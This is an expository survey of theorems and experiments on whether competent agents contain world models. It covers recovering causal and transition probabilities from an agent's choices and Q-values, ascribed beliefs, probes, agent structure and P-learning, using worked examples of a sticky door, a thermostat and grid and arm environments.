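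Let p be the unknown chance that a swollen door opens. Under the mixture, the door is open with probability qp + (1 − q). Both colours are equally good when this equals one half, which happens at

q = 1 / (2(1 − p)).

A perfect robot changes colour at q = 5/7, or about 0.71. The observer solves for p and gets 1 − 7/10 = 0.3.

If the robot would show green under the original change, as it does when the wood isn't swollen, the observer instead mixes that change with "the door will be locked shut". The door then opens with probability qp, so the robot changes colour at q = 1/(2p).

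| Change | Mixed with | Robot changes colour at q = | Recovered chance of opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wood swollen | door wedged open | 0.71 | 0.30 |
| Wood not swollen | door locked shut | 0.56 | 0.90 |
| Rain | door wedged open | 0.86 | 0.42 |
| No rain | door locked shut | 0.60 | 0.84 |

The third row gives the next unknown, the chance s that rain swells the wood. After rain, the door opens with probability 0.3s + 0.9(1 − s). Setting this equal to 0.42 gives s = 0.8. The same method applied to the fourth row gives a 0.1 chance of swelling on dry nights. The general proof also works backwards from the utility, using the probabilities already found to solve for the next one.

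The observer can work out the arrows from the same comparisons. If the observer fixes the wood as swollen and varies the rain, the robot changes colour at the same q, so rain has no direct effect on the door. If the observer varies only the rain, that q changes, so rain must act through the wood. If the arrow ran from the wood to the rain instead, forcing it to rain would not affect the door.

The wedge and the lock provide known odds, as the drums of lottery tickets do in Nayebi's theorem. One decision is therefore enough, and the repeated pushes used in the 2025 proof are unnecessary.

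### Errors that accumulate

A robot with δ = 0.1 may switch from one colour to the other anywhere that their chances of winning are within 0.1 of each other. For swollen wood, the observer's estimate of p could therefore be between 0.22 and 0.36, when the true value is 0.3. The estimate of s is less precise because it combines three such estimates. It could range from about 0.58 to 1, when the true value is 0.8.

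Calculating s also requires dividing by the difference between the chances of opening for unswollen and swollen wood, which is 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6. If those chances were 0.31 and 0.30, an error of 0.005 in the chance of opening after rain would shift the estimate of s by 0.5. The agent has little reason to know about causes that barely affect its score, and an observer can learn little about them from the agent's choices.

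*proof explained for robust agents learn causal world model*, a blog post, identifies three further assumptions in the proof for imperfect agents. The agent must choose deterministically, its regret must be small after each possible observation and not only on average, and its choices must switch in the same simple pattern as a perfect agent's. The last assumption isn't needed when there are only two colours, because a robot can switch back and forth only where both colours satisfy the regret bound, which keeps the estimate within the same range.

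Richens and Everitt tried the procedure on simulated data from 1,000 random environments, each with two hidden yes-or-no variables. They recovered graphs and probabilities from policies with bounded regret and measured how the errors depended on the bound. This tests the recovery procedure, but not whether an agent trained in the ordinary way would become robust enough for the theorem to apply.

### How much robustness is realistic?

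The proof assumes that the robot is told which change has occurred, or the odds if it is a mixture. *Summary of robust agents learn causal world model*, from the same series of posts, objects that this is unnatural, since real agents have to detect changes with their senses. Richens and Everitt answer that being told makes the task easier. An agent that can do the task without the information could also do it when told, by ignoring what it is told, so the theorem would still apply.

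The logic is sound, but the result may apply to very few agents. The proof includes changes under which the robot observes nothing. Unless it has some other information about the change, the robot must show the same colour whether the door is wedged open or locked shut, so it will fail in one of the two cases. To satisfy the premise, an agent must learn about the change some other way, such as through a period of practice, and keep that information in memory, as in Yamin and colleagues' theorems.

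An agent that is told about a change still has to work out the consequences. If the robot is told "It will rain tonight", for example, it must infer how the rain will affect the wood and the door. Richens and Everitt compare this to a doctor who moves to a ward where all the patients have received an unfamiliar treatment. The doctor knows about the treatment but can't experiment on the patients, and must judge their risks from an understanding of how treatment, diseases and symptoms affect one another.

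The breadth of the family of changes matters more. Suppose only the weather ever changes, and the robot hears the chance of rain each evening. It should show green unless that chance is above 81%. A robot that knows this one threshold is perfectly robust to changes in the weather, and it doesn't need to know that wood swells. An observer couldn't recover the chances of opening after rain and after a dry night from its choices, because 0.40 and 0.92 would give nearly the same threshold as the true 0.42 and 0.84. Richens and Everitt expect that agents robust to fewer changes will reveal some causal knowledge, but less than the full graph.

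The theorem also requires that the best policy depend on the environment's probabilities, which rules out tasks like running the fan in the insulated workshop. And it holds only for "almost all" environments. If swollen and unswollen doors opened equally often, rain's effect on the wood wouldn't affect the robot's best choice, so the observer couldn't recover it. Such exact coincidences have probability zero if the environment's parameters come from a smooth distribution, but near-coincidences have positive probability and are almost as much of an obstacle when the agent is imperfect.

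### When the agent's decision changes the world

The lamp doesn't affect the rain, the wood or the door. Richens and Everitt assume throughout that the decision is unmediated in this way, meaning that it influences the utility directly and not by changing the environment. This is true of forecasting and classification, but not of a robot that pushes the door itself. Richens and Everitt expected that the proof could work without the assumption.

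In *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*, Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025) proved that agents robust to distribution shifts learn causal world models even when their actions affect the environment. An earlier workshop version, *Causal Discovery via Adaptive Agents in Multi-Agent and Sequential Decision Tasks*, gives the example of an agent that controls a sprinkler. The month affects the chance of rain, and both rain and the sprinkler wet the grass. The agent is rewarded for wet grass and penalized for using the sprinkler.

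Suppose wet grass earns a reward of 1, running the sprinkler subtracts 0.2, and the sprinkler wets dry grass 90% of the time. It rains on 40% of July days. The observer announces that with probability q it will be an ordinary July day, and otherwise it will certainly rain. The sprinkler helps only on a dry day, so it is worth running when q × 0.6 × 0.9 exceeds 0.2. A perfect agent starts running it at q of about 0.37, and the observer can use this threshold to calculate the 40% chance of rain.

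The calculation uses the sprinkler's 90%, and the workshop version assumes that the observer already knows such figures. Its algorithm starts with which variables the decision directly affects, what else affects them, and with what probabilities, and recovers the rest of the graph. The causal knowledge it extracts is therefore mainly about the parts of the world that the agent doesn't directly control, whereas the 2025 theorem recovers the effects of the agent's own actions. In the sprinkler example, the observer could also find the 90% by mixing "certainly dry" with "certainly rain", since the agent would then start the sprinkler at q = 0.2/0.9.

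The workshop version also requires an exactly optimal agent, and its algorithm's running time grows exponentially with the number of variables, but it covers more situations. Ceriscioli and Mohan show that one robust agent can be enough to recover the causal model of an environment that several agents share, and to work out the best policies for the other agents. They also apply the method to environments with hidden states by treating two successive time steps as one large graph.

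### Why new goals don't settle the direction

Richens and colleagues compare their 2025 theorem with the 2024 one and conclude that adapting to new environments requires strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals. In their example, the state consists of two variables, X and Y, that change in the same time step, and X causes Y.

Let X be rain and Y be swollen wood, and suppose the robot sees both each morning. The transition probabilities then include the chance of each combination:

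| | Swollen | Not swollen |
|---|---|---|
| Rain | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| No rain | 0.05 | 0.45 |

One can build this table by first drawing whether it rains, with probability 0.5, and then whether the wood is swollen, with probability 0.8 if it rains and 0.1 if it doesn't. One can also first draw whether the wood is swollen, with probability 0.45, and then whether it rains, with probability 0.89 if the wood is swollen and 0.18 if it isn't. The second method wrongly treats swollen wood as a cause of rain, but both methods give the same transition probabilities, so the same policies are optimal for every goal in the unchanged environment.

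The two graphs give different predictions once someone intervenes. If the caretaker dries the wood every night, rain still comes on half of all nights under the first graph, but on only 18% under the second. A robot that has to bet on the rain after this change needs to know which graph is right.

Some transition probabilities contain information about causal direction. If the robot could dry the wood itself, the probabilities for that action would show that drying it has no effect on the rain. The causal direction is ambiguous when variables change together and the agent can't manipulate them separately.

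The need for causal knowledge also limits what an agent can learn from data. Richens and Everitt consider a system that predicts a label from some features and must keep working when the distribution of either one changes. Data from a single environment can establish how often the features and labels occur together, but in general not which causes which, no matter how much is collected. No training method can then guarantee low regret after all such changes without further assumptions or data. Even unlabelled examples from the changed environment can help, because if the labels cause the features, a change in the distribution of labels will change the distribution of features too.

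### Effects of actions and counterfactuals

The computer scientist Judea Pearl distinguishes three levels of causal question. The first is about what tends to occur together, the second about what an intervention would do, and the third about what would have happened if something had been different.

Nayebi places the fixed-environment theorems at the second level. His Corollary 1 adds to his theorem about average regret the assumption that the transition probability for an action is close to the probability when someone forces that action. The model recovered from the agent then gives the effects of the agent's actions, and any mismatch between the two probabilities adds to the error bound.

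The mismatch can be large if something hidden influences both the action and the result. Suppose a caretaker usually pushes a door only after hearing the latch click free. The door might open on 60% of the caretaker's pushes but on only 30% of pushes made at random times. Someone who took the 60% as the effect of pushing would overestimate it by 30 percentage points.

By Corollary 2, the third level generally can't be recovered, even if the recovered effects are exactly right and the agent is optimal at every diagnostic goal. Suppose a push opens the door with probability 0.3 and a kick opens it with probability 0.6. The robot pushes, and the door stays shut. These two probabilities don't determine how likely it is that a kick would have opened it.

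Suppose a push opens the door with probability 0.3 and a kick with probability 0.6. If a push fails, the probability that a kick would have worked depends on how the two outcomes are related. If the door's stiffness varies from moment to moment, and a kick works whenever a push would, the probability is 3/7, or about 0.43. If pushes and kicks succeed or fail independently, it is 0.6. If a kick works only when a push would have failed, perhaps because the two strain different parts of the latch, it is 6/7, or about 0.86. The transition probabilities are the same in all three cases, so a robot can be perfect at every goal and still have no basis for choosing among these answers.

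The exception is a deterministic environment, where an action taken in a given state always has the same result. Every transition probability is then 0 or 1, so these probabilities determine what would have happened if the robot had tried the other kick.

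## What does it mean for an agent to contain a model?

An observer can work out from a competent robot's choices that a push opens the sticky door three times in ten. Whether the robot therefore contains a model of the door depends on what "contains" means. Researchers use at least four definitions, besides Conant and Ashby's, which even a fan that never turns off can satisfy:

| Kind of model | Definition | Test |
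|---|---|---|
| Recoverable | The agent's policy determines the transition probabilities, within some error | Offer the agent bets and calculate the probabilities from its choices |
| Ascribed | An observer can consistently interpret the agent's internal states as beliefs | Assign a belief to each internal state and check every possible update |
| Represented | A simple function of the agent's internal activity gives the state of the world | Fit such a function, then alter the activity and see whether the behaviour changes to match |
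| Component | One part of the agent holds a model, and another part consults it to make plans | Find the part, change its contents and see whether the plans change to match |

Richens and colleagues use "contain" in the recoverable sense. Their procedure works even on a system whose internal workings are private, but it doesn't show where in the agent the information is or what form it takes.

### Beliefs that an observer ascribes

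Virgo and colleagues prove their theorem for an agent and an environment that are both deterministic and change in discrete steps. The agent's internal state x determines its action, and a rule u(x, s) gives its next internal state after a sensor reading s. The environment's current state y and the agent's action together determine the environment's next state and the sensor reading.

The observer chooses a good set G of acceptable combinations of x and y. The agent is a good regulator if G contains a non-empty set R that the agent and environment never leave once inside. Virgo and colleagues call R a regulating set. Because G can restrict the agent's own state as well as the environment's, the definition also covers an animal that regulates its body temperature.

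A simple example is a thermostat with two internal states, on and off. The room warms by one degree per step when the heater is on and cools by one degree when it is off. The sensor reads "cold" at 19°C or below, "warm" at 22°C or above, and "fine" in between. "Cold" turns the thermostat on, "warm" turns it off, and "fine" leaves it as it is. The good set contains every combination of room temperature and thermostat state in which the room is between 19°C and 22°C.

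If the thermostat starts on at 19°C, the room warms to 22°C, cools to 19°C and repeats the cycle forever. The regulating set R consists of the six combinations in this cycle: on at 19, 20 or 21 degrees, and off at 20, 21 or 22. The observer reads the beliefs directly from R:

ψ(x) = all environment states y for which (x, y) is in R.

A thermostat therefore "believes" that the room is at 19, 20 or 21 degrees when it is on, and at 20, 21 or 22 when it is off.

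These beliefs must change as a reasonable person's would. Someone who knows that the room is at 19, 20 or 21 degrees and heats it for one step can infer that it is now at 20, 21 or 22. A reading of "fine" narrows this to 20 or 21. The thermostat stays on, and its belief still includes both temperatures. A reading of "warm" leaves only 22, but the thermostat turns off and believes 20, 21 or 22. Virgo and colleagues allow this loss of information, as long as the thermostat never rules out a temperature that the person would consider possible.

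The goal can also be written as a function of the internal state. Let φ(x) be the set of environment states y for which (x, y) is in G. The theorem is that the agent is a good regulator, with sets G and R, exactly when the beliefs ψ update consistently, at least one belief is non-empty, and every belief ψ(x) lies within φ(x). The last condition means that the agent always believes it is achieving its goal. The proof matches the conditions for a good regulator with the conditions on beliefs, one by one. For example, the agent and environment never leave R exactly when the beliefs update consistently.

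Virgo and colleagues stress that the observer can use the true environment as the agent's model but doesn't have to. Suppose another room warms and cools by only half a degree per step. The same thermostat would regulate that room too, so the observer can ascribe to it the beliefs that the slow room is between 19 and 21.5 degrees when the thermostat is on, and between 19.5 and 22 when it is off. These beliefs remain consistent even when the thermostat is in the fast room, where no reading ever contradicts them. The observer therefore can't tell from the ascribed model how quickly the real room heats up.

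The ascribed model can also be trivial. Virgo and colleagues give the example of a doorstop, which has only one internal state, so the theorem ascribes to it one unchanging belief, that the world is somewhere in the regulating set. By contrast, a detective who rules out suspects one by one has beliefs that depend heavily on the evidence. Both satisfy the theorem, so Virgo and colleagues reject Conant and Ashby's conclusion that designers of regulators might as well start by building a model.

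The beliefs in this theorem list possibilities without giving their probabilities. A robot that believes only that a push may or may not open the door has the same belief about a door that opens on 30% of pushes as about one that opens on 90%. Virgo and colleagues say that it isn't obvious how to extend the theorem to environments that involve chance.

### Beliefs that need not be true

Decision theorists had long attributed beliefs to agents based on their choices. In the 1950s, the statistician Leonard Savage proved that anyone whose preferences among acts obey certain axioms behaves as if maximising expected utility under some set of beliefs. Such results are called representation theorems.

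The axioms require preferences to be coherent but don't require beliefs to be accurate. The robot that wrongly believes pushing the sticky door works 60% of the time can still satisfy them, and Savage's theorem then attributes that 60% belief to it.

Richens and colleagues illustrate the problem with a policy that chooses uniformly at random among all actions. Suppose a robot tosses a coin to decide whether to push or pull a door. An observer could say that the robot believes both actions have the same effect, or that it doesn't care whether the door is open. Both explanations fit the robot's behaviour, but it needs only a coin to behave this way.

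The 2025 theorem avoids this problem by requiring success in the real environment. Richens and colleagues add that current AI systems don't satisfy Savage's axioms, and that Savage's theorem needs a ranking of all possible acts, while a policy reveals only the act the agent ranks highest. Virgo and colleagues' theorem falls between Savage's and the 2025 theorem. It requires real success, so some interpretation with the true environment must exist, but the observer can still choose a false one.

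### What a network's activity represents

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, define a model by what happens inside a neural network. The network turns an input into internal activity Z, and then turns Z into an output. It contains a world model if a simple function g of the activity matches a simple description φ of the world W:

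g(Z) = φ(W).

In practice, "simple" often means linear, so g is a weighted sum of the activity of the network's units. Researchers call such a function a probe. Without this restriction, a complicated enough g could compute the answer itself, and its success would reveal little about the network.

Li and colleagues then add conditions that exclude uninteresting cases. A model is *learned* if no equally simple function of the input would give the same answer. Suppose each press of a button switches a cellar light on or off, and a robot that can't see the light receives a record of the presses. If the light started off, it is on after an odd number of presses. No weighted sum of the record separates odd from even, so if a weighted sum of the activity in the robot's neural network does, the network must have computed something. If the input includes a sign that reads "the light is on", finding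 that information in the network is much less impressive.

A model is *emergent* if no simple function of the output gives it. A robot trained to announce whether the light is on would fail this condition, because its task is to output that fact. Finally, a model is *causal* if it affects the output in the expected way. The paper's example is a network that learned to predict the next character in Amazon reviews. One of its neurons tracked whether the reviewer was pleased. The network wrote negative reviews when researchers fixed that neuron at zero and positive ones when they fixed it at one.

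Li and colleagues cover only the state of the world and leave the effects of actions to future work. A robot could therefore have a world model in their sense just by representing that a door is closed, even with no information about what pushing it would do. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) is stricter and requires a model to predict how the environment changes when the agent acts.

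The difference matters for the 2025 theorem, which assumes that the agent sees the full state. If the input already contains the state in a simple form, a representation of it doesn't count as learned under Li and colleagues' standard. Comparing their definition with the theorem would require looking inside the robot for the number 0.3, not just for "closed".

Richens and colleagues raise two concerns about probes. Researchers train the probe, so it can be unclear whether the model is in the agent, the probe or the two combined. The test for causality may also be circular. To pass it, the agent must act sensibly after someone alters its representation of the world, which is much like coping with interventions. The 2024 theorem shows that an agent that copes with enough interventions must already have a causal model.

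### A component that the planner consults

Many people picture an agent that contains a model as having one part that stores what it knows about the world and another that uses this knowledge to make plans. Wentworth's *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem* (2022) asks when good performance implies such a structure.

Wentworth describes two subsystems, a search process and a world model. The search process takes a goal from a fairly broad range and returns a plan, though it needn't try every possible action. The world model takes in observations and responds to queries from the search process. Each subsystem interacts with the rest of the agent only through a defined interface. Once you know what has passed through that interface, you can learn nothing more about the subsystem's contents from the rest of the agent, apart from random noise. Statisticians call such a boundary a Markov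 blanket.

His definition suggests a test. If the robot has a component that stores 0.3 as the probability that a push works, changing that number to 0.6 should make the robot choose plans that suit a looser door, whatever the goal. Its search process should otherwise work as before.

The conjecture is roughly that a system very probably contains both subsystems if it robustly steers distant parts of the world into a small range of outcomes. Thomas Kwa offered $5,000 for a precise version with a proof. Wentworth warned that "behavior equivalence gets no credit", and named the good regulator theorem as an example of a result that shows only behavior equivalence.

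### Three test cases

An observer can ascribe beliefs to the thermostat, but can't recover the room's transitions from its policy, because the same policy works in the fast room and the slow one. Its switch represents whether the room most recently reached 19 or 22 degrees, but the switch position is also the thermostat's output, so this representation isn't emergent. The thermostat also has no search process, and nothing that such a process could use.

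An agent can be a lookup table of correct first moves. An environment with 20 states and five actions has 2,000 transitions. If each bet is on 100 tries of one transition, there are 101 thresholds per transition, so a table with 202,000 entries can list the right lamp colour for every bet. After setting the lamp, the robot can move at random, since the goals have no deadline. It has no regret on any of these bets, and an observer can recover every transition probability to within 0.01.

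An observer can also ascribe beliefs to this robot, but they may be as trivial as the doorstop's, because the table doesn't change when the robot sees the door open. The robot looks up a bet and retrieves a single colour, and no internal activity represents the world beyond the input and output. Li and colleagues similarly deny that a program has a model of tic-tac-toe if it predicts the next board by looking up the sequence of moves. The robot also never plans, so the table isn't a component that a planner consults.

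The distinction is less clear if someone compresses the table. For each transition, the robot needs to store only the threshold at which the correct colour changes, which is 30 out of 100 for a probability of 0.3. The compressed table is therefore a list of estimated transition probabilities, although the robot only compares them with the threshold in each bet.

A commenter on Wentworth's post describes an agent that never stores a world model. The agent starts with some plan and samples a batch of possible world models. It scores each model by how well it fits the data and adjusts the plan slightly to suit each one, with larger adjustments for models that fit better. It then discards the batch and repeats the process with a new one.

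Suppose the robot has seen three of ten pushes work and must bet on the next one. Its plan is a single number, the probability of showing green. In each round it guesses a value p for the chance that a push works, and weights the guess by p³(1 − p)⁷, the probability of its data if the guess were right. Guesses below one half move the plan towards red, and those above move it towards green. A guess of 0.3 has about 30,000 times the weight of a guess of 0.9, so over many rounds the plan moves to red. The robot never calculates a best estimate of p or stores a distribution over its possible values.

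With enough data and computing time, such a robot could do well on all the counting bets, so an observer could recover the probabilities. The observer could also ascribe to it beliefs that become more precise as its record grows. A weighted sum of that record gives the share of pushes that worked, but that share doesn't count as learned because the input already contains it.

The commenter argues that for every agent with separate modelling and planning, one can build an agent like this that eventually reaches the same plan, though usually with more computation. Modelling and planning may still be separable in this construction, since the steps that sample and score models could count as one subsystem, which sends weighted models to another that adjusts the plan. The commenter suspects that one could mix the two further, until it would be hard to say objectively that the agent forms a model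 at all.

| Kind of model | Thermostat | Lookup table | Agent that never stores a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recoverable | No | Yes | Yes |
| Ascribed | Yes | Yes, but possibly trivial | Yes |
| Represented | Only in its output | No | Only in its data |
| Component | No | No | Unclear |

### Which kind of model do the theorems establish?

The 2025 theorem establishes a recoverable model, as do its extension in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* and Nayebi's theorem on average regret in fully visible environments. Goyal and Yadav's result also establishes a recoverable model, but of the agent's observations. The 2024 theorem recovers a causal model from an agent's choices. Virgo and colleagues' theorem establishes an ascribed model.

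Nayebi's theorems about memory come closest to showing that an agent must represent a model, because they concern what the agent must store internally. They show that the agent's memory must differ between histories that call for clearly different bets, but not that a simple function can recover that difference from the memory.

For example, suppose a robot has to remember whether a sign read "left" or "right". It tosses a coin and stores the result as one bit. It then stores a second bit, which is the same as the first if the sign read "left" and different if it read "right". The robot can always recover what the sign read by comparing the two bits, so its performance doesn't suffer from forgetting. But no weighted sum of the two bits separates "left" (00 or 11) from "right" (01 or 10), so a linear probe of this memory would fail.

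None of the results based on regret shows that an agent has a separate component that serves as its model. Regret depends only on the agent's policy, so a planner and a lookup table with the same policy have the same regret. A theorem that assumes only low regret must hold for both, so it can't show that the agent has a component that the table lacks. Wentworth also wants a theorem that allows hidden states, which the 2025 theorem doesn't.

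A theorem about structure therefore needs a further premise about the agent's insides, such as a limit on the length of its program. *Ruling Out Lookup Tables* (2025) shows how such a limit can exclude a table. If a table has N cells, counting inputs and outputs, and nᵢ of them hold entry i, it needs at least

Σ nᵢ log₂(N/nᵢ) bits.

For the 202,000 bets, this comes to about four million bits, or half a megabyte. A robot that answers all of them correctly with a shorter program can't be using a table that lists each bet separately. But this doesn't show that the robot plans, since a robot could also pass the test with a compressed table of the 2,000 thresholds, which would fit into about 14,000 bits.

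*Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem* (2024) outlines a more ambitious result. The theorem would guarantee a minimum amount of agent-like structure (a world model, a planning module and a representation of the agent's values), given the length of the agent's program, how long it has run and how close its performance is to ideal. According to the post, this is not yet even a conjecture, because nobody has defined "amount of structure" precisely enough. A limit on computing time might also help, since the agent that never stores a model usually needs more computation than one that does. The commenter who proposed that agent suggested trying to prove that the most efficient version has to separate modelling from planning.

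## What do the values learned by model-free agents reveal?

An agent's choices show only how it ranks its options, so proofs based on choices need many carefully designed bets. Many model-free agents also store a number for each option, the Q-value Q(s, a), which is the expected future reward of taking action a in state s and then following the policy. Each step of delay multiplies a reward's weight by a discount factor γ, which is less than 1.

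The agent can learn its Q-values from experience without predicting the next state. Accurate Q-values still depend on how the environment behaves, through the Bellman equation:

Q(s, a) = Σ P(s'|s,a) × [r(s') + γV(s')],

summed over the possible next states s'. Here r(s') is the reward for arriving in s', and V(s') is the expected future reward from there. The bracket gives the worth of landing in s', so a Q-value is the average worth of the states an action might lead to. In *Inverting the Bellman Equation*, Alistair Letcher and colleagues worked out when an observer who knows the Q-values, the policy, the rewards and γ can solve this equation for the transition probabilities.

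### One goal leaves the dynamics open

Suppose a maze gives a reward of 1 at the exit and nothing elsewhere. For an agent that takes the shortest route, the value of a cell depends only on its distance from the exit. The agent's Q-values show whether a move brings it closer to the exit, but not which of two equally distant cells the move leads to. An observer may therefore be unable to reconstruct the map from the agent's values, even if they are all correct.

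Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, called two models value equivalent if the right-hand side of the Bellman equation is the same under both, for a given set of policies and value functions. They pointed out that a planner with limited memory can therefore use a simple, wrong model that ignores whatever doesn't affect value, and argued that this principle underlies the success of systems such as MuZero, which plans its moves in chess and Go with a learned model. They proved that the set of equivalent models shrinks as one adds policies and functions, until only the true model is left. An agent trained on several goals has a value function for each, so its training may supply the extra functions.

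### A door with three positions

Suppose the sticky door can also stop halfway. A push at the closed door leaves it closed with probability 0.5, half open with probability 0.2 and open with probability 0.3. The robot also has a motor that moves the door to any position in one step. It earns a reward of 1 when the door reaches the goal position, which ends the task, and γ is 0.9.

If the goal is an open door, a successful push earns 1 immediately. After any other result, the robot uses the motor and earns the reward one step later, when it is worth 0.9. The Q-value of pushing is therefore 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.93. An observer can calculate the 0.3 chance of success from the Q-value, but can't tell how the other 0.7 divides between closed and half open, because every split gives the same Q-value.

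Training the robot on the other two positions as goals adds two more equations:

| Goal | Worth of landing on closed | Worth of landing on half open | Worth of landing on open | Q-value of pushing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.93 |
| Half open | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.92 |
| Closed | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.95 |

The second row gives a probability of 0.2 for half open, which leaves 0.5 for closed. Two goals are enough here because the probabilities must add up to one. With all three rows, the observer can solve the equations without using that fact.

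In general, the worths form a matrix M with a row for each goal and a column for each next state. For each state and action, the Bellman equation becomes the linear system

M·P = Q,

where P lists the probabilities of the next states and Q lists the Q-values for the different goals. If the columns of M are linearly independent, M has full rank and at most one P fits. A new goal helps only if it values the next states in a new way. Doubling the reward for an open door would add a row to the table but no information.

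The robot would never push this door, because the motor is better for every goal. An observer would therefore learn almost nothing about pushing from its choices, but could work out all three probabilities from its Q-values.

However, the calculation magnifies errors. The worths in each row differ by only 0.1 because the robot can recover in one step wherever a push leaves the door. An error of 0.01 in a Q-value therefore shifts the corresponding probability by 0.1. With γ = 0.99, the same error would shift it by 1. Letcher and colleagues prove that, for general finite environments, the error in P is at most proportional to the error in the Q-values, but the factor depends on M and can be large.

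### How many goals are enough?

In a finite environment with random transitions, having as many goals as states is enough for almost every choice of rewards (the exceptions have probability zero). The ordinary set of goals, "reach this state" for each state, also works for almost every discount factor. Letcher and colleagues give a three-state example where this set fails only at γ = 1/√2.

Fewer goals are enough if each action can lead to only a few states. If there are at most N possible next states, N − 1 goals with generic rewards are enough when the observer knows which states they are, and 2N − 1 are enough when the observer doesn't. In an environment with 20 states, 19 such goals are therefore always enough, compared with millions of counting bets in the 2025 proof.

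If the observer knows that the environment is deterministic, one generic goal is enough. Suppose slightly different rewards make the closed, half-open and open positions worth 0.88, 0.91 and 1. A Q-value of 0.91 then means a push leaves the door half open. *Inferring Transition Dynamics from Value Functions* (2025) used the same idea to find the next state from a single reward, provided no two states have the same value. The observer must know that the door is deterministic, because a push that leaves it closed three times in four and opens it otherwise also has a Q-value of 0.75 × 0.88 + 0.25 × 1 = 0.91.

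With a single goal, recovery is exact if every Q-value is within Δ/(2(1 + γ)) of its true value, where Δ is the smallest gap between the states' worths. Here Δ is 0.03, so this condition requires Q-values accurate to within about 0.008. The ordinary maze reward isn't generic in the required sense, because it gives many cells exactly the same worth.

Learning more about a single reward can't generally replace learning about new goals. Suppose a push jams the door permanently in one of three positions, which then give 0, 1 or 2 points per step. A door that jams in these positions with probabilities ¼, ½ and ¼ gives the same average reward as one with probabilities ½, 0 and ½. Because the door stays jammed, the two doors have the same Q-values for every discount factor and every policy. Letcher and colleagues prove that different environments with matching Q-values like these exist for any number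 of states from four up, whatever the single reward is.

Environments with continuous states, such as the angles of a robot arm, have infinitely many possible next states, so the conditions usually concern which regions the goals cover. Suppose the dynamics are deterministic, each goal is to come within a distance σ of some point, and the task ends on arrival. If there is such a goal for every point within σ of the state space, the Q-values determine the dynamics. For any two states, some goal region contains one but not the other. Landing in the region is worth 1 and landing outside it at most γ, so the Q-values for that goal differ depending on which of the two states an action leads to.

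Rewards that fall off with distance along a bell curve can do the same with finitely many goals. For states with d dimensions, 2d + 1 goals are enough if the value function is sufficiently smooth and the agent follows the same policy for every goal. If the dynamics are random, the proofs require infinitely many goals and a single policy for all of them. Nobody has yet proved a result for an agent whose policy changes with its goal in an environment with random, continuous dynamics.

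### P-learning

An observer can solve M·P = Q directly in a small environment. For larger ones, Letcher and colleagues introduced P-learning, which reverses the usual training. Q-learning adjusts the Q-values until they agree with transitions in the environment. P-learning keeps the Q-values fixed and adjusts a model until its transitions agree with them:

1. Start with a guess at the model, usually an untrained neural network.
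2. Pick a goal, a state s and an action a.
3. Use the model to generate a next state s', and use the agent's policy to choose an action a' there.
4. Calculate the mismatch r(s') + γQ(s', a') − Q(s, a).
5. Adjust the model to reduce the average mismatch, and repeat from step 2.

If the dynamics are random, each adjustment uses two independently generated next states, because squaring the mismatch from a single sample would penalise the model for that randomness. The agent never acts in the environment during this process.

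Letcher and colleagues prove that, for finite tables, P-learning converges to whichever best-fitting model is closest to the initial guess. If M has full rank, only one model fits best, so the initial guess doesn't matter. Otherwise the guess determines whatever the Q-values don't. Suppose the observer has only the goal "open" for the three-position door and keeps the probabilities adding up to one. An initial guess of ⅓ for each position leads to 0.35 for closed, 0.35 for half open and 0.30 for open. An initial guess of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 leads to 0.55, 0.15 and 0.30. The probability of open is 0.30 in both cases because the agent's Q-values determine it, while the other two probabilities depend partly on the observer's guess.

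### Experiments in four rooms

Letcher and colleagues trained model-free agents in FourRooms, a grid of 68 open cells divided into four rooms. They extracted a model from each agent, used it to plan for two goals the agent had never pursued, and tested the plans in the real grid. The new goals were to reach a target cell while avoiding certain unsafe cells.

| Version | Dynamics | Training goals | Plans for the new goals |
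|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic | Every move goes in the chosen direction | 1 | Optimal |
| Windy | Half of moves go as chosen, and a quarter veer off to each side | 4 | Within about 1% of optimal |
| Teleporting | Four cells send the agent to a random cell in the opposite room | 20 | Within about 0.1% of optimal |

The first two results used extra help that the theory allows. In the deterministic version, the experimenters added random noise to the reward so that no two cells had the same worth. In the windy version, they built into the extraction the fact that each move ends in the same cell or one of its four neighbours, which reduced the unknowns for each move from 68 to 5.

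The teleporting version needed far fewer than the 68 goals of the general guarantee. But nearly all of its moves are deterministic. For one of the new goals, entering a teleporting cell also ended the task, so a mistake about where those cells lead couldn't have affected the plans for that goal.

A world model extracted from too few goals can be dangerous. *Extracting World Models From Q-values*, an earlier poster on the same project, describes a test in a 68-state grid. The model extracted from 30 goals led to dangerous behaviour, the one from 35 gave safe but inefficient plans, and the one from 40 was perfect.

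### An arm that learned about speed

In Reacher, the simulated two-jointed arm, the four training goals were fingertip positions one unit from the arm's base. These goals cover far less than the theorem requires. Letcher and colleagues planned inside the extracted model for three new goals: a fingertip position twice as far away, a particular pair of joint angles, and a particular pair of joint speeds. The resulting policies were close to optimal on all three.

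Training on positions can teach an agent about speed because speed affects how soon the arm will reach its goal. Two states with the same fingertip position but different speeds usually have different values, so the Q-values contain information about both position and speed. Letcher and colleagues informally hypothesize that a few goals about some variables tend to produce an accurate model of all the variables that affect them.

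The extracted model was much more accurate than the Q-values it came from, with a normalised squared error of 0.00012 compared with 0.57. This is probably because small mismatches between steps accumulate in the Q-values. If every Q-value is within e of the value implied by the next step, its total error can still reach e/(1 − γ), which is 100e for the γ of 0.99 used here. Extraction relies on the agreement between one step and the next, which the agent's training directly improves.

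Low model errors can be misleading, though. In MountainCar, where a weak car must rock back and forth to climb a hill, the extracted model had a normalised error of 0.0067. The car's position ranges over 1.8 units, and it moves at most 0.07 units per step. If the error is relative to the variance of the states, as is usual, a model in which the car never moves would have an error of about 0.006. The extraction also starts close to such a model, since its network predicts the current state plus a small correction. The planning tests are better evidence, because a model in which the car never moves can't be used to plan a route up the hill.

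A second MountainCar agent, trained on speeds instead of positions, yielded almost the same model as the first. The two models were about 42 times closer to each other than to the true dynamics. Agents with different goals can therefore encode similar dynamics, but the shared error may also come from using the same extraction method.

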